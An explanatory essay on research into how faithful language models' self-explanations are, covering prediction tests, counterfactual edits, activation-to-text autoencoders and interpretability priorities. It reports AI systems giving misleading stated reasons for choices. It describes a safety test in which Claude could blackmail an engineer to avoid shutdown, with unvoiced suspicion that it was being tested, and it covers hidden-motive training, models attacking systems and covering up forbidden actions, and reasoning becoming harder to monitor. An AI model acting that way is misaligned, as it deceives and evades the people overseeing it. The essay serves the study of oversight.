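A researcher can catch an unfaithful explanation by planting the cause of an answer. The researcher adds a cue to a question, such as a note recommending answer B, and picks out the cases where the model switches to B. The cue caused the switch, so a faithful explanation should mention it. Mayne and colleagues argue that this test is yielding fewer usable cases, because newer models seldom change their answers in response to such cues. If a cue changes only two answers in a thousand, the researcher has only two explanations to examine.

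A language model's explanation of itself can be judged by whether it is true or by whether it helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. An explanation can pass either test and fail the other. For example, "I chose B because the note recommended it" may be true, but it won't help anyone predict the model's answers to questions without notes.

An explanation can improve an observer's predictions even when it names the wrong cause, if that cause usually occurs with the real one. Suppose a model rejects loan applicants because of their district but gives low income as the reason every time. Among 100 other applicants, income and district point to the same decision in 90 cases, so an observer who believes the explanation predicts 90 decisions correctly. If the observer would have predicted 70 correctly without it, the explanation has cut the errors from 30 to 10. Only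 the ten cases where income and district point to different decisions could reveal that the explanation is wrong.

### Predicting answers to changed questions

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models, including versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5. They turned records from seven datasets into short descriptions, for example of a patient or an employee, and asked a yes-or-no question about each. They paired each question with a second one about another case that differed in at most two features. Five language models then predicted the tested model's answer to the second question, with and without its explanation of its first answer.

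Across 7,000 pairs of questions, every model's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which is 11% to 37% of the largest improvement possible. The conclusion was the same when the predictors read the model's step-by-step reasoning instead of the explanation it wrote for users.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether this required any self-knowledge by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the share of the possible improvement that each kind of explanation achieved for the top three models in each family.

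| Model family | The model's own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations did better than other models' explanations in every family, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged access to their own reasons. But the advantage is small. Other models' explanations gave between 88% and 95% of the benefit, so most of the benefit comes from reading a sensible argument for the answer, whoever wrote it. The rest could arise without introspection, because a model that writes down the argument it rates as most convincing will tend to reveal its own leanings.

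Researchers disagree about introspection in language models. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) says self-explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspective analysis, while Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* reports evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states.

Some explanations misled the predictors. For about 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors made a wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 could go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It went straight, and explained that with equal numbers it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. The men died both times, which fits a preference for saving women but not the stated principle. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

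The moral dilemmas also showed the smallest average benefit, 6% of the possible improvement, compared with 43% for questions about diabetes. The misleading explanations didn't usually involve sensitive characteristics. In the income data, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes in race, sex and age made little difference. Mayne and colleagues infer that the models had trouble putting their use of relevant features into words and weren't mainly hiding social bias.

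*From Plausible to Actionable* objects that many tests of faithfulness assume a model always gives the same output for the same input, though language models often don't. Mayne and colleagues estimated that an observer who knew a model's most likely answer to every question could have achieved only 78% of the nominal improvement for one model and 91% for another. The explanations achieved about 35% for both, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

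These averages come from a setting where the models had no obvious reason to mislead anyone and the observers were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also included people as observers. Explanations helped both people and language models predict a model's answers, and made the people more confident. They also weakened a tendency to assume that the model would repeat its original answer, especially when that answer was wrong. The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers constructed the changed questions. Similarly, in the loan example, a set of applicants with few exceptions would make the explanation that cites income look better than it is.

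### Counterfactuals that a model writes about itself

Some self-explanations are easy to check by running the model again. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), language models had to edit an input so that their own decision would change. If the decision changes, the edit is a correct counterfactual explanation, and the edited parts contain a contrastive explanation.

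Larger models did better. More of their edits changed the decision, and the edits increasingly targeted the evidence people considered relevant. Mayne and colleagues found a less consistent pattern with their test. Explanations improved with model size in the Qwen 3 family but showed no clear trend among the proprietary models.

When the prompt guided the models with a rationale, their edits became smaller and closer to human judgment but were less likely to change the decision. An evaluator who only asked people whether the explanations looked reasonable would therefore have chosen the worse prompt. According to the study, even an edit that does change the decision is evidence about the model's behavior, not a view of its internal reasoning.

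### Translating internal activity into text

Between reading a prompt and producing a word, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can try to read these instead of relying on what the model writes. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model to do this:

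1. The *verbalizer* receives an activation from the original model and writes a description of it.
2. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.
3. Training rewards both copies when the reproduced activation is close to the original.

The idea is that if one can rebuild the activation from a description, the description must have captured something about it. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet, the description included the rhyme "rabbit" before the model reached the end of the line.

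Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the method's use in safety tests. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would. In a simulation where Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown, it sometimes wrote nothing about a test, but the descriptions of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." Similar descriptions appeared 16% of the time in a test of destructive actions during coding, although Claude never voiced suspicion there. They appeared for 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1% of real conversations.

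The last figure is reassuring because it shows that the method doesn't find suspicion everywhere, but the suspicion could still come from the verbalizer. The verbalizer is a copy of Claude, so it might recognize an artificial scenario from details in the activation and add the comment about a test itself.

In another experiment, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive that produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Auditors using the new method identified the motive in only 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data that caused it, but with other tools for examining the model they succeeded less than 3% of the time.

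The descriptions can also be false. One described a text as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when it didn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness, and a false sentence isn't penalized if the reconstructor learns to ignore it. Invented thoughts are harder to check than invented phrases, which a reader can compare with the text. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them by other means. The method also takes a lot of compute, since it generates hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words) for every activation.

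The Jacobian lens, a tool that needs less computation, uses one fixed linear calculation per layer to read out the concepts a model represents there. It averages the effects of small changes in the activations over many positions in the text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that discarding the noisiest positions makes the lens better at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. They ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

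### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into parts that people can interpret and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) announced in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team now favors work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Complete understanding has proved difficult, while translation into text has become practical enough for Anthropic to use in monitoring.

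The other reasons concern what models have started to do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. Mayne and colleagues' favorable results came from older models, so they may not hold for models that write out less of their reasoning.

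Lindsey is also cautious about the replacement, methods that read a model's internal activity. They are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard, but they can catch problems that reading the model's outputs would miss.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which they could measure progress (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

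Researchers at the company Goodfire are more hopeful about mechanisms. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, find that individual neurons in language models can be described concisely and behave predictably, although many researchers had considered them too tangled to study directly. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its early evidence of tangled neurons. In one early image model, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, but with ordinary improvements to the architecture, at least 99% are. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. Even if it holds, explaining one answer still requires combining a great many descriptions of neurons.

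### What attribution and logic can still offer

SHAP is a poor fit for long prompts, because deleting half the words usually leaves text that nobody would write. Zhu and colleagues raise a further problem for systems that plan, call other software and act on the results. If SHAP treats the system's components as features, most subsets produce no meaningful output, because the system can't plan anything sensible without the component that reads its surroundings.

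Attribution is more useful inside the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, which divide the credit for an output among internal features and the connections between them. Only trained researchers can interpret the graphs. Attribution can also help check a model's explanation of itself. Mayne and colleagues mention a test that compares the parts of the input that mattered for the answer with those that mattered for the explanation. The test rests on the assumption that the two should match.

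The methods that prove abductive explanations have so far worked only on networks far smaller than a language model. But we can still use the definitions to determine what would refute a self-explanation. GPT-5.2 in effect claimed that equal numbers were sufficient for it to go straight. A single case in which the numbers are equal and it swerves refutes that claim, provided that repeated runs show the swerve wasn't a chance variation.

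In a narrow enough setting, one can check every case. Suppose a hospital describes patients to a language model using a fixed form with eight features, each with three possible values, and the model explains a diagnosis by citing two of them. Keeping those two fixed leaves 3⁶ = 729 combinations of the other six. If the model's random variation is switched off, running it on all 729 will either find a combination that changes the diagnosis or prove that the two features are sufficient for it.

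With eight more features on the form, there would be over four million combinations, so the hospital might prefer to test a sample. If 300 randomly drawn patients with the same two values all get the same diagnosis from the model, the hospital can be 95% confident that exceptions make up no more than 1% of such patients. The explanation is then a well-tested anchor, though not a proved one. Neither checking every combination nor testing a sample covers a patient whom a doctor describes in different words.
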